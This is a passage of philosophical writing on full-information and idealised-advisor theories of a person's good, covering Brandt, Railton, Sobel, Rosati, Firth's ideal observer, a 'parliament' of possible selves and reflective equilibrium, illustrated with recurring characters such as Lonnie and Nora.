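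Some desires that most people would hope to lose might also survive. Brandt acknowledges that some are "so firmly learned at an early age" that nothing extinguishes them, and that they count as rational by his definition. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. His examples are a man who eats compulsively despite being fully aware of the danger, and an alcoholic who can't control his drinking even after losing his family, job and friends. If facts can't remove their desires, Brandt has to call those desires rational.

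Sennett says it is speculation at best, and question-begging at worst, to claim that the alcoholic hasn't really taken in the facts. He seems right if the only evidence for the claim is that the man still wants to drink, because we could then say the same about any desire we dislike, and none could pass the test.

A better defence is that Brandt means very little by "rational" here. He says only that the desire is not irrational, which does not imply that anyone ought to have it. But Brandt also wants "rationally desired" to replace "good" for every philosophically important purpose. If it can, the alcoholic's next drink is good for him, at least considered by itself. But if the phrase means only that learning the facts wouldn't remove the desire, it is too weak to replace "good".

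Sennett suggests that three categories might be more natural than two. Desires that the facts weaken would be irrational, desires that the facts create or strengthen would be rational, and desires that the facts leave unchanged would be neither. Brandt would then no longer have to call the craving for drink rational. But many harmless tastes, such as Nora's liking for the crunch of a salad, would also be neither, so the classification wouldn't tell us what is wrong with the craving.

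The chapter on Brandt's instrumentalism also distinguishes two readings of the test, by analogy with Mill's appeal to people who know both of two pleasures. On the "democratic" reading, whatever the informed majority chooses is a higher pleasure because they choose it. On the "elite" reading, their education and experience enable them to recognise a pleasure that was already higher. Applied to Brandt, the democratic reading makes a desire rational if it survives for any reason, including stubborn early conditioning. The elite reading would let us dismiss the alcoholic's craving as having survived for the wrong kind of reason. The test constitutes rational desire on the democratic reading and tracks it on the elite one, which therefore needs an independent standard of rational desire that Brandt was trying to do without.

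Brandt cites research into actual therapies as evidence, but Sennett points out that many of these combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, perhaps because a relaxed person takes in information more easily. Their success therefore doesn't show what facts would do alone. For many desires, nobody knows whether they would survive Brandt's procedure, so we often can't say which of someone's desires are rational even if we accept his definition.

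### From wanting to advising

Apart from Firth's, the constructions discussed so far depend on what a better-informed person would want. This causes trouble when being informed changes what the person needs. In an example from the essay by crazy88 and a co-author, someone wants to go to a film, and it would be good for her to look up the showing times. A fully informed version of her would already know the times, so she wouldn't want to look them up. If her good were whatever that version wants, it wouldn't include looking up the times.

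The same problem affects anything worth doing because of something we lack, such as asking for directions or seeing a doctor about an unexplained pain. It also arises in reverse, when the informed self has new interests. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. The informed self wants to tackle another hard problem, but that desire seems to have little bearing on what a good life would be for the labourer.

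The solution is to treat the informed self as an advisor. According to Norlin (1995), a review of Connie Rosati's work on these theories, the question "What is good for me?" becomes a question about what my fully informed self, my "Ideal Advisor", would have me pursue. Railton first imagines the actual person, *A*, as *A*+, who has the knowledge and powers listed in the table. He then asks what *A*+ would want *A* to want, or more generally to seek, if *A*+ were in *A*'s actual condition and circumstances. Railton calls something good for *A* if it would satisfy the interests that *A*+ identifies. Since *A*+ can rank these interests, we can also ask how close *A*'s present wants are to what is best for him.

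This gives the right answer for the moviegoer. Her circumstances include not knowing when the film starts, so her advisor can want her to look up the times without wanting to do so herself. Smith (2009), a later paper by Michael Smith, gets a similar result without mentioning advice. It holds that judging something desirable in certain circumstances means believing that one would want it to happen in those circumstances if one were fully rational. The moviegoer's circumstances again include her ignorance. The important change is therefore that the idealised person's desire must concern the actual person's situation, with all its limitations, whether or not we imagine one self advising another.

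### Learning what the advisor would want

Nobody can consult Lonnie-Plus, but Railton thinks people can often get closer to what their fully informed selves would want by trial and error. Suppose Lonnie gives in to his craving for milk and feels much worse. Later, still longing for something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up and drinks two bottles. His mood improves within a few hours, so he buys more for the night and wakes up feeling much better. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why they help.

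Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. He uses it to argue that a person's interests can help explain how his desires develop, and are not just a label for what he would want if better informed. He also derives some qualified predictions, for example that people should usually judge their own interests better than others do, and that they should agree more about what is desirable in areas of life where they are most alike. He does not claim to know that these predictions are correct, but he thinks it counts in their favour that they fit widely held views.

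The mechanism depends on feedback, so it should work well for food and drink, where mistakes make people feel ill. Railton also applies it to a student who intends to become a mathematician but discovers, after taking courses in both subjects, that philosophy suits her better. He accepts that people can live normal lives without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests. Sidgwick's contented pig would be an extreme case, because he never feels that anything is wrong.

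### What the advisor goes by

Shemmer argues that the advice model specifies who gives the advice but not how the advisor should reach it. The informed self has goals of his own. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his wish tells us little about what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, an informed self might want a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. We would think he had a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer, not that hard work was good for the actual self.

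Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent to someone means trying to promote his well-being, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Shemmer also considers letting the advisor recommend whatever he wants for himself, except things his actual self wouldn't enjoy. An advisor who has learned to appreciate fine wine would then not recommend an expensive bottle to someone who couldn't taste the difference. Shemmer objects that this again relies on the ideas of pleasure and well-being that the theory is meant to analyse.

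Railton's wording suggests a possible answer. Lonnie-Plus is asked what he would want if he were to take Lonnie's place, whereas John never expects to become his neighbour. Ordinary concern for his own future might therefore give Lonnie-Plus a reason to advise well, without any benevolence toward someone else.

This helps, but we still need to know what Lonnie-Plus keeps of himself when he imagines being in Lonnie's position. He should imagine having Lonnie's palate, or he would recommend the expensive wine. If he also adopts all of Lonnie's aims, he can only advise Lonnie on how to achieve them, including how to satisfy his spite toward Tad. If he keeps his own aims, he may want things for Lonnie that Lonnie would find baffling. A rule between these extremes would have to distinguish the attitudes that count as part of Lonnie's circumstances from those that are open to correction, and full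 information doesn't supply such a rule.

Shemmer illustrates the problem with an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. After converting, he wants his actual self to convert too. Shemmer proposes that the informed self, as advisor, must be able to justify his advice, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Since the facts didn't require the conversion, the advisor may have no justification that such a person could accept. This condition is less obviously circular than requiring benevolence, but it depends on what counts as a good justification. Shemmer concludes that even the most defensible version of Railton's view doesn't match our intuitions about well-being.

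### Lewis's smaller change

Lewis avoids some of these difficulties by changing the person less. On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal condition for valuing it is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Someone who has never tasted pineapple would have to imagine as fully as possible what eating it is like, but he would not have to know every fact or reason perfectly. The moviegoer can therefore imagine an evening at the cinema in every detail and still not know when it begins, so her needs are the same as those of the person whose attitudes count.

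A smaller change also corrects fewer mistakes. Lonnie could vividly imagine drinking a glass of milk without learning that he is dehydrated, unless his acquaintance with the milk has to include its effects on him. Because Lewis's account looks at desires about desires, it would give great weight to Nora's wish to be rid of her appetite for salad, if she still had that wish after fully imagining life with and without the appetite. Railton's advisor also has a desire about a desire, but his concerns what a less informed version of himself wants, while Nora would be judging her own appetite.

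### One observer or an advisor for each person

Firth's ideal observer is not a version of Lonnie or of anyone else. On Firth's analysis, as Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes it, to apply an ethical term to something is to say that "any ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way. Firth gives the observer these traits:

- omniscience about non-moral facts;
- omnipercipience, the ability to imagine everything vividly, including how each person involved would experience an event;
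- disinterestedness, or having no stake in what happens to particular people;
- dispassionateness, or freedom from emotions such as jealousy that would favour or disfavour someone;
- consistency;
- being a normal person in all other respects.

The first item leaves out moral facts to avoid a circle, since the observer's reactions are supposed to explain what moral judgements are about.

Suppose Lonnie and Tad are both ill and want the last bottle of water in a shop. Lonnie-Plus may want Lonnie to buy it, and Tad-Plus may want Tad to buy it. Both could be right about what is good for the person they advise, but that doesn't settle who ought to get the water. An ideal observer could answer that question, perhaps by preferring that the sicker man have it.

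The observer's verdict would apply to everyone, so people could also disagree about what it is. If Lonnie says water is good for Lonnie and Tad says it is bad for Tad, they aren't contradicting each other. But if they disagree about who ought to have the bottle, and the answer depends on a single standard, at most one of them is right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on these grounds. However, the theory ensures that there is an answer only if all ideal observers would react the same way. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's view that if ideal observers would agree about some moral issues but not others, the result would lie between a fully objective morality and a fully relative one.

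The observer can't easily account for what is good for Lonnie in particular. It could approve of Lonnie's going to the coast because he loves the sea, but the approval would still be the observer's. If the observer approves because the coast is good for Lonnie, we need another theory of what "good for Lonnie" means. An advisor does better because he starts from Lonnie's own tastes and capacities.

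An advisor who doesn't know everything may also have more authority over the person he advises. Firth himself wrote that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that this makes it unclear how we could know the observer's reactions, or why they should bind or motivate us. He recommends a more modest observer based on Adam Smith's impartial spectator. In Smith's account, people learn to see themselves as others see them, notice that actual onlookers are sometimes misinformed or biased, and begin to imagine one who is neither, which they can do without knowing everything.

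This spectator is easier to consult, but it might share the prejudices of its society. Ben-Moshe notes that a spectator in a slave-owning society could weigh the interests of "all concerned" and still consider only slaveholders. He therefore adds a second stage, in which the spectator takes the perspective of anyone the action affects. This correction is plausible, although a critic could say that the decision to count everyone is already a moral one.

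A theory can use both observers and advisors. Railton uses an idealised self to explain what is good for a person, and then explains moral norms in terms of what would be rational from a "social point of view", where the interests of more than one person are at stake. Someone deciding impartially between Lonnie and Tad would first need to know how much the water would help each of them, and Lonnie-Plus and Tad-Plus are meant to answer that kind of question.

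## Whether a fully informed self could compare lives and speak for the actual person

Lonnie-Plus can tell that clear fluids would be better for Lonnie than milk because the choice depends on a few facts about dehydration. Choosing between whole lives, such as a monk's and a trial lawyer's, is harder because Lonnie-Plus would have to know what each life would be like for Lonnie and then prefer one. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is "unworkable", largely because nobody could make such comparisons. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, has similar doubts, and adds that even if an advisor could compare the lives, the actual person might have no reason to listen.

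Rosati says we would like to have a "birds-eye point of view". One individual could occupy this standpoint, but it would take in all the points of view that individual would have in leading different lives. The question is whether such a standpoint is possible.

### Learning about a life by report or by living it

Sobel relies on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

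The claim about experience extends the pineapple example to whole lives. Lonnie-Plus could learn from a report on the monastery when the monks get up, what they eat and how many leave, but he might not learn what the silence is like after twenty years. If he can't learn that from a report, he has to live both the monk's life and the lawyer's, in some sense, before he can judge them.

If Lonnie lives his possible lives one after another and remembers each, the earlier ones will affect the later ones. Campbell (2006) points out in *Phenomenal Well-Being* that if several of someone's possible lives include 1963, the news of John F. Kennedy's assassination will have its genuine effect on her only the first time. The order matters even more for a life that depends on not knowing the alternatives. If Lonnie became a monk, he would enter the monastery at eighteen, and his life would differ from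 that of a monk who remembers forty years in court.

Sobel thinks the most plausible way around this is an amnesia model. Lonnie-Plus lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next as if it were his only one, and so on. When he has finished, he gets all his memories back and compares the lives.

Sobel sees two problems with the model. First, suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. By the time Lonnie-Plus compares his lives, the memories of all of them have shaped his outlook. He may remember the monk's contentment the way an adult remembers being terrified of the dark, as something he certainly felt but can no longer take seriously. Second, the process might drive him insane.

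Requiring the advisor to be sane would deal with the insanity, but a mind that could take in thousands of remembered lifetimes at once without harm might be too unlike Lonnie's for its preferences to set a standard for his good. Some defenders of idealisation answer that Sobel is imagining an ordinary human being with ordinary weaknesses, and that a sufficiently powerful mind would cope. This is a fair answer to the worry about insanity, but it makes the advisor stranger and so gives Lonnie more reason to ask why he should follow the advice.

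The problem about memory is more serious. One reply is that living a life doesn't always make someone a better judge of it. A heroin addict feels an overpowering desire for heroin, but that desire is no reason to give heroin to someone who has never tried it. On this view, Lonnie-Plus should predict what each life would be like and judge it by Lonnie's *present* values. He should not take on the outlook of each life in turn, so he doesn't need amnesia.

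This seems right about heroin. It works less well for parenthood or a religious vocation, where the experience may give someone a new aim that she is glad to have. If Lonnie-Plus judged every life by Lonnie's present values, he would tend to favour lives like Lonnie's present one. To avoid that, he would need a way to tell whether a new outlook is an improvement or more like an addiction, and knowing all the facts about both outlooks doesn't give him one.

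### Comparing lives that suit different people

As Norlin explains Rosati's argument, choosing to live obtusely rather than sympathetically stifles sensibilities that the sympathetic life would develop, whereas eating liquorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change what a person likes. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own on which to base a preference. This argument does not depend on the limits of memory.

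Rosati refers here to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who defends an older view, found in Sidgwick, that comparing one person's possible lives raises the same problem as comparing the well-being of different people. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of someone considering marriage who knows they would wish they were single if they married, and wish they were married if they stayed single. An advisor who adopts both outlooks gets opposite answers, and one who adopts neither needs some other basis for choosing.

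Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine a fully informed advisor leads to difficult problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. That seems fair. People who have changed a great deal, such as religious converts or former soldiers, often remember living with two very different outlooks and firmly prefer one of those lives. But they prefer it as the people they have become, and someone who had changed in the opposite direction might be just as firm.

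Campbell gives the most detailed reply to this group of objections. He imagines an idealised person who can live any of her possible lives without any memory of being anyone else. Afterwards she wakes as if from a dream and remembers the life perfectly. She compares the lives two at a time, as often as she likes, and asks only which felt more satisfying. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one for a rough tie and none for a loss.

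The points are needed because two lives that each roughly tie with a third may not tie with each other. Life X may feel about as good as Y, and Y about as good as Z, even though X feels clearly better than Z. X then scores three points, Y two and Z one, which gives a usable ranking.

Campbell applies this model to two of Rosati's worries. The first is that the idealised person may herself be too obtuse to appreciate other outlooks. Campbell replies that she has all the sensibilities that belong to a life while she is living it, so her obtuseness can only distort her memory of it afterwards, and he thinks repeating the comparison should correct this. The second worry is that nobody can feel a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at the same moment. Campbell replies that we can compare experiences without having them together, as we do with the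 tastes of chocolate and strawberry, which nobody can fully appreciate at the same moment.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could compare very different lives, but it works because Campbell tells the idealised person what to compare. He acknowledges that a serial killer's life might be the most satisfying one, and that she might not want it. If we ask her which life she *wants*, she has to weigh satisfaction against honesty, achievement and everything else she cares about, and the weights will depend on her outlook at the time. If we tell her to consider only satisfaction, we have assumed what is valuable, which violates neutrality. Campbell can accept this because he wants to explain only how good a life is from the inside, which he distinguishes from well-being as a whole. It is harder to accept in a theory of well-being.

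A narrower version of the objection about comparing lives therefore remains. Lonnie-Plus may be able to remember any number of lives accurately, but his memories don't include a standard for ranking them.

### How the information reaches the person

Information can also affect a single desire differently depending on how someone receives it. Brandt's therapy requires people to call the facts to mind repeatedly and vividly. Loeb objects that the number of repetitions can itself change their reactions, by making them bored, bitter or indifferent. A smoker who watches a film of lung surgery might be horrified the first time and eat lunch while watching it the fiftieth time. She has the same information both times, so it is hard to say which reaction is the informed one.

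Campbell avoids this through amnesia, which makes every repetition feel like the first. Brandt can't use this solution because he needs the effects of repetition to build up. Otherwise, the person bitten by a terrier would never lose her dislike of dogs.

Which facts the person receives also matters. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, notes that Brandt's patient draws on the science of his own day and on publicly accessible evidence. Loeb thinks this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. A smoker in 1900, for example, could have passed Brandt's test without learning that smoking causes cancer. Loeb also objects to removing the limit and requiring all the facts, because learning enough could take several lifetimes.

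Velleman's argument, in a passage that Campbell quotes, starts from the fact that no actual person can know everything. Someone would need a significantly different psychology to do so, and many different changes might make it possible. One version of Lonnie might know everything because he has a much larger memory, and another because he is calmer and can attend to upsetting facts for longer. If these two want different things, there may be no answer to what Lonnie would want if he knew everything. We could pick one change, but we might be choosing arbitrarily or because we like the result.

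A similar difficulty arises with even a small amount of information. A doctor could tell the smoker what percentage of her lung capacity she has lost, show her an X-ray, or take her to a cancer ward for an afternoon. None of these would mislead her, but they would probably affect her desires differently. A requirement that the information be vivid would favour the ward visit. It would also favour a lifelike reminder of how pleasant a cigarette is after dinner, and someone would have to decide how much time to give to each.

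These differences don't matter when every reasonable way of informing a person leads to the same desire. Lonnie would presumably stop wanting to drink milk no matter how he learned that it would make him worse. The differences do matter for choices like the one between the monastery and the law, where he has strong reasons on both sides and a vivid description of either option could sway him.

### Advisors of different ages, and one who looks down on the person

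Sobel raises another problem, which remains even if we have settled how to idealise people. A person's outlook changes with age, so we also have to choose the age at which to idealise them. Campbell illustrates this with Susan, who is now fifty. We could idealise her as she was at five or at twenty, or as she is now. If fully informed, Susan at twenty might recommend adventure, while Susan at fifty might recommend security. Idealising her as she will be at the end of her life, when she has the most experience, doesn't solve the problem, because she could still live in many different ways and would become a different old woman in each.

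Choosing one age without a reason would be arbitrary, and combining the advice requires a rule for trade-offs. Her advisors at different ages might all agree, but that would need an argument. Railton's account idealises the person as she is when the question arises, which gives Susan one advisor for each decision. Still, her advisor at fifty may think that what her advisor at twenty recommended was bad for her, and it isn't obvious that the younger one should settle a decision that affects all the years between.

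Sobel's last objection is that a fully informed self might consider the actual person better off dead. Lonnie-Plus has grown used to an extraordinary level of understanding and experience. He might see Lonnie's life as most of us would see our own after an accident that caused severe brain damage. Sobel worries that Lonnie-Plus might reach this conclusion because Lonnie's life is so much worse than his own, even though it is perfectly good for Lonnie. Sobel does not claim that death can never be good for someone.

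One answer is that Lonnie-Plus would recommend raising Lonnie to his own level instead, but Lonnie-Plus is hypothetical, and nobody may know how to do that. A better answer starts from evidence that people typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as a gain of the same size. Their preferences can therefore change with the starting point from which they compare things, and experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences. To make Lonnie's preferences consistent, a procedure would have to replace such comparisons with evaluations of the outcomes themselves. Lonnie-Plus would then no longer see Lonnie's condition as a terrible loss. If he also accurately understood Lonnie's psychology, he would know how much Lonnie enjoys a swim in the sea.

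This largely answers the objection, although it adds consistency to the procedure as well as information. Railton's wording also helps, since he asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were to be in Lonnie's position, and Lonnie is not grieving for powers he never had.

### A parliament of possible selves

Many of these problems arise because a single advisor has to know about every life. One proposal replaces him with a parliament of versions of the same person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths. Lonnie's parliament might include a monk, a lawyer, a father of four and several older men who regret different things. They would vote on the options open to Lonnie and trade votes with one another. No member has to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia, and voting provides a way to handle disagreements between members of different ages.

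The proposal's supporters offer it as a way for an AI system to estimate what is valuable for someone, not to define it. They argue that this makes Sobel's objections less damaging, because an estimate only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. A definition of Lonnie's good would have to give a plausible answer in every case, so a few possible lives that no advisor could judge would be a serious problem.

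This distinction is useful, but an estimate can be right or wrong only if there is a fact for it to match. If the parliament is estimating what Lonnie-Plus would want, the doubts about whether Lonnie-Plus could have a coherent view still apply. If it is estimating what is good for Lonnie regardless of what any version of him would want, idealising subjectivism is false. And if something is good for Lonnie because the parliament decides it is, the parliament defines his good instead of estimating it.

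More modestly, Lonnie's good could consist in whatever nearly all his reasonably well-informed selves would agree on, and be indeterminate beyond that. Many good definitions leave some cases open, and we would be suspicious of a definition of "heap" that specified an exact number of grains of sand. Similarly, the monk's life may be neither better nor worse for Lonnie than the lawyer's, nor exactly as good. The parliament could then be a decent guide to what these selves agree on. But we would have to give up the hope that full information will settle the hardest choices, which are the ones where people most want advice.

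The parliament also has problems of its own:

- No member has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge those of the others.
- If most of Lonnie's possible lives would drive him mad, a random selection of members would produce a vote by the mad. Someone would have to decide who is sane enough to sit.
- The members might not vote in Lonnie's interest. A member might favour whichever life would make Lonnie most like himself, or prolong the debate in order to go on existing.
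- A simulation detailed enough to predict the votes might create conscious beings, to whom its makers would have obligations.

The voting rule is the hardest of these matters to settle. Few philosophers think a vote among different people fully resolves how to weigh one person's good against another's, and it is unclear why a vote among versions of one man would do better. The rule could give each life one vote, or it could give more votes to the lives Lonnie is most likely to lead. The parliament gets rid of the amnesia, but anyone who sets it up still has to choose a standard for weighing the lives.

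### Why the actual person should care

Even if Lonnie-Plus, or the parliament, reaches a clear conclusion, the actual person may not care about it. Rosati argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and that full-information accounts don't guarantee this. In an example that Norlin describes, a man freely points out his friends' faults and makes them uncomfortable. To understand their discomfort fully, his informed self must empathise with them, and may therefore want him to be more tactful. But if the actual man has no empathy, this may not move him. Rosati compares him to someone who hates chocolate and doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants one.

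The comparison isn't quite fair to Railton, because an advisor who imagined himself in the position of someone who hates chocolate would recommend a different dessert. Tubert makes a related point about reasons for action in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, arguing that such an advisor is so closely tied to the actual person's psychology that his advice can't yield reasons unconnected with that person's motivation.

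The tactless friend is a harder case than the man who hates chocolate. If the friend's advisor treats his lack of empathy as a fixed fact, like a dislike of chocolate, the advisor can recommend tact only on the grounds that it might be useful. If the advisor treats it as a defect to correct, the advice rests on a concern that the friend doesn't have. Rosati's objection seems strongest in cases like this one, where becoming informed requires new feelings as well as new beliefs.

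According to Norlin, Rosati asks what people could care about under "ordinary optimal conditions", in which they are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. She doesn't require that they already care about everything that is good for them. Ordinary optimal conditions are already a small idealisation, so Norlin thinks Rosati's arguments count only against *full* information. He thinks she might accept a theory based on what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. He also points out that whether real people would care about their advisors' wishes is an empirical question.

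Other philosophers reject the requirement itself. Sarch (2010) states it roughly as the view that something can intrinsically enhance a person's well-being only if that person is capable of caring about it, and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. In a supporting example from Campbell, someone forces an addict to give up his addiction, and the addict never becomes able to appreciate the change. It doesn't seem absurd to Campbell to say that the addict is better off, perhaps because he has more dignity or autonomy.

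An idealising subjectivist would have to give up a lot to follow Sarch. A lecture note from MIT OpenCourseWare presents full-information theories as attempts to combine two principles. The internalist principle is that how things go for someone depends substantially on what she desires, and the epistemic principle is that it depends substantially on how well she understands the facts. Loeb doubts that such theories can accommodate both. The two principles are easy to combine in Lonnie's case, because he wants to feel better and needs to know what will help. They conflict when information gives someone desires that have no basis in the ones she had before.

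*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* treats the demand that a person's good not be alien to her as the intuition behind desire-based theories. If subjectivists gave up that demand, they could say that the addict is better off, but they would have much less reason to consult an idealised version of *him* rather than any well-informed judge.

Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivational system. Someone may have ideals that conflict with her current motives, so these accounts can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that we can treat those ideals as part of the motivational system. If the tactless man admires considerate people and would like to resemble them, his advisor can appeal to that. This reply probably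 covers many people, since most of us would like to be better in some ways, but it doesn't cover a man who has no such ideal and sees nothing wrong with the way he is.

### A brain the size of a galaxy

The gap between advisor and person becomes much wider if we take full information literally. An ordinary brain couldn't hold every fact about the universe, and an ordinary mind might lack the concepts to understand them. One thought experiment therefore gives the informed self a brain as big as a galaxy. This self shows the original person the world it would like to create, in which patterns of light bounce between microscopic mirrors. The patterns carry out a computation that the informed self can't explain to him. It compares the result to happiness, or perhaps to abstract jazz, and thinks "no" is the closest short answer to whether the computation is conscious. It warns him that creating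 a world of puppies playing in the grass instead would be a colossal mistake.

A person who went through the process that produced his fully informed self would agree with that self. This doesn't show that the informed self is right about what is good for him, because a brainwashed person would also agree with his brainwashers. The informed self may have discovered something valuable that the actual person can't yet see, or the process may have replaced his values with different ones. Philosophers who think value is independent of anyone's attitudes can say there is a fact about which of these happened. Those who think idealised attitudes constitute value can't appeal to such a fact, so they need another basis for the authority of the process.

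It might come from trust. Patients often follow a doctor's advice without understanding it, and they can be right to do so because doctors have a record of curing illnesses that patients already wanted to be rid of. The enlarged brain could earn the same kind of trust by giving excellent advice on health, money and friendship. But it could not earn trust this way for its advice about the mirrors, because the man has no aim to check the results against.

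Shemmer argues that what an informed self could reasonably want someone to want is limited by what information it could reliably convey to him. The enlarged brain can't convey the appeal of the mirrors, so by this limit it couldn't reasonably ask the man to want them. The limit may be too strict, since a three-year-old can't understand why she should learn to read. But she will probably understand it as an ordinary adult, which is a much smaller leap than the man would have to make.

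Someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would consider its pain and what it still enjoys. She probably wouldn't also ask what the dog would want if it had full information and a brain able to understand it. Very little about such a being would come from the dog, and almost as little about a fully informed human might come from the actual person. Murphy quotes a remark by Sobel, who thinks that the limitations full-information accounts remove have a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value things as we do. Someone who could never forget, lose touch or run out of time might not see much point in a reunion with an old friend.

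The authority objection seems to defeat the assumption that more information always gives the advisor more authority, but I would not say that it defeats every informed advisor.

### Stopping closer to the person

A natural response is to idealise the person less. Another thought experiment describes a ghost version of the actual person, which has unlimited patience and can go anywhere in space and time. It can look closely at other people's lives and replay events to see what would have happened if someone had acted differently. But it is not much cleverer than the original, and it can't modify its own mind. Lonnie's ghost could find out that he is dehydrated, watch him spend forty years as a monk and, in another replay, forty years as a lawyer. It would know far more than Lonnie, but he could understand its reasons, and it would still care about recognisably similar things.

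Lonnie has much more reason to listen to an advisor like this than to the galaxy-sized brain. But the advisor is worse at comparing lives, if Sobel is right that some lives have to be lived to be understood. The ghost can watch the monk pray every morning without finding out what prayer is like for him, so it may have to leave some lives unranked. It will also share any of Lonnie's blind spots that come from the limits of his intelligence or sympathy. If the tactless man can't empathise with his friends at all, his ghost could watch them wince for years without understanding why.

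The limit is also difficult to state. Norlin suggests setting it by what a person is capable of knowing, but Lonnie may be capable of knowing more after a year in a monastery, ten years of training in philosophy, or taking a drug that improves his memory. Each addition might correct some mistakes while making the advisor a little less like him. A subjectivist could let Lonnie decide which additions he trusts, but he would decide with the same limited knowledge that led us to look for an advisor.

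If Lonnie valued both the monk's peace and the lawyer's ambition, even an advisor who stopped at exactly the right point would have to decide between them. The advisor could tell Lonnie how much of each he would get, but further facts about the two lives might not settle how much each should count.

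## Adding coherence: reflective equilibrium

Even if Lonnie can't work out from further facts how to weigh the monk's peace against the lawyer's ambition, he has other values that bear on the choice. He may think, for example, that people shouldn't walk away from relatives who depend on them, or that resisting temptation is more admirable than avoiding it. If he tries to make these views fit together, he will probably have to give some up, and the rest may favour one of the two lives.

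Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles fit together after she has adjusted them to each other. Philosophers also use the name for the process of reaching it. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the idea to Nelson Goodman, who wanted to explain what justifies our rules of inference. Goodman thought we change a rule if it allows an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Rawls later gave the method its name and used it in ethics to justify his theory of justice.

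Goodman and Rawls used reflective equilibrium to ask what justifies a view. An idealising subjectivist would use it as part of an idealisation procedure, which demands more of the method. A justified belief can still be false, but if idealised attitudes constitute value, no further fact about value could make the result wrong.

### From first judgements to a stopping point

Suppose Nora wants to work out how much she should do for strangers. She starts with the judgements she already makes, but Rawls would have her use only her "considered" ones. These stay stable over time, and she makes them when she can concentrate and has the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well. She would leave out, for example, what she thought about charities just after a fundraiser woke her up.

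Her considered judgements can be general as well as about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have them "at all levels of generality", so she can start from "everyone's life matters equally" as well as from "I should have stopped to help that man". Principles always cover more than one case, and the entry describes them as candidate descriptions of the moral outlook that her judgements express.

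Nora then looks for principles that would account for her judgements. She might try "one ought to prevent a death whenever that costs less than €500". This fits her view that she should rescue someone from a pond even if it ruins her phone. But if she could go on preventing deaths at that price, the principle would require her to give away all her savings, which she thinks nobody has to do. She could change her mind about the savings, or limit the total that the principle requires her to give. Either change might conflict with something else she thinks, so she keeps revising her judgements and principles until she finds no conflict that she would resolve by a further change. She has then reached a reflective equilibrium, which is provisional because a new case or argument could upset it.

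So far Nora has used only judgements and principles, which makes this *narrow* reflective equilibrium. In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels promoted a *wide* version, in which people also test their principles against background theories, for example about human psychology or the role of morality in society. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the requirement that the evidence for these theories should be largely independent of the judgements and principles they are used to assess. Otherwise Nora could protect her savings by adopting a theory that generosity ruins people's characters, even if her only evidence for it was that it gives the answer she wants.

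### Three judgements about saving a child

The following case is adapted from a well-known example by Peter Singer. Suppose Nora thinks that:

1. she ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond, even if it ruins her €200 coat;
2. she doesn't have to give €200 to save the life of a child in another country;
3. if she ought to save a nearby child at a certain cost, she ought to save a distant child at the same cost.

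Judgements 1 and 3 together imply that she ought to give the €200, which contradicts judgement 2. She can restore consistency by giving up any one of the three:

| Nora gives up | What she then thinks | A principle that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement 1 | She doesn't have to save either child | Helping strangers is generous but never required |
| Judgement 2 | She ought to save both children | People ought to prevent deaths at small cost, wherever they would happen |
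| Judgement 3 | She ought to save the child in the pond but not the one abroad | Duties to rescue people weaken with distance |

To check this, let *p* be the claim that she ought to save the nearby child and *q* the claim that she ought to save the distant one. Nora began with *p*, not-*q* and "if *p*, then *q*", which can't all be true. If she gives up judgement 1, *p* and *q* are both false, and the conditional can still be true because she has no duty to the nearby child. If she gives up judgement 2, *p* and *q* are both true, as the conditional requires. If she gives up judgement 3, *p* is true and *q* is false, which is consistent because she no longer accepts the conditional.

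Most people would find judgement 1 the hardest to give up, and Nora's confidence in each judgement may guide her. But consistency gives her no reason to prefer one row of the table to another. Requiring principles to be simple and cover many cases may count against the third principle, because she would have to say how quickly duties weaken with distance. The other two are about equally simple.

The conflict also depends on the factual assumption that €200 would save the distant child. If it wouldn't, Nora could keep all three judgements. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) summarises a paper in which Manuel Cordes argues that a principle fits a judgement about a case only given certain beliefs about the facts. His example is the rule in British law against trying someone twice for the same crime, which came to clash with people's moral judgements after DNA testing was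 introduced. Some apparent conflicts of value are therefore best left to the informing stage of an idealisation procedure. But suppose Nora knows that €200 would be enough.

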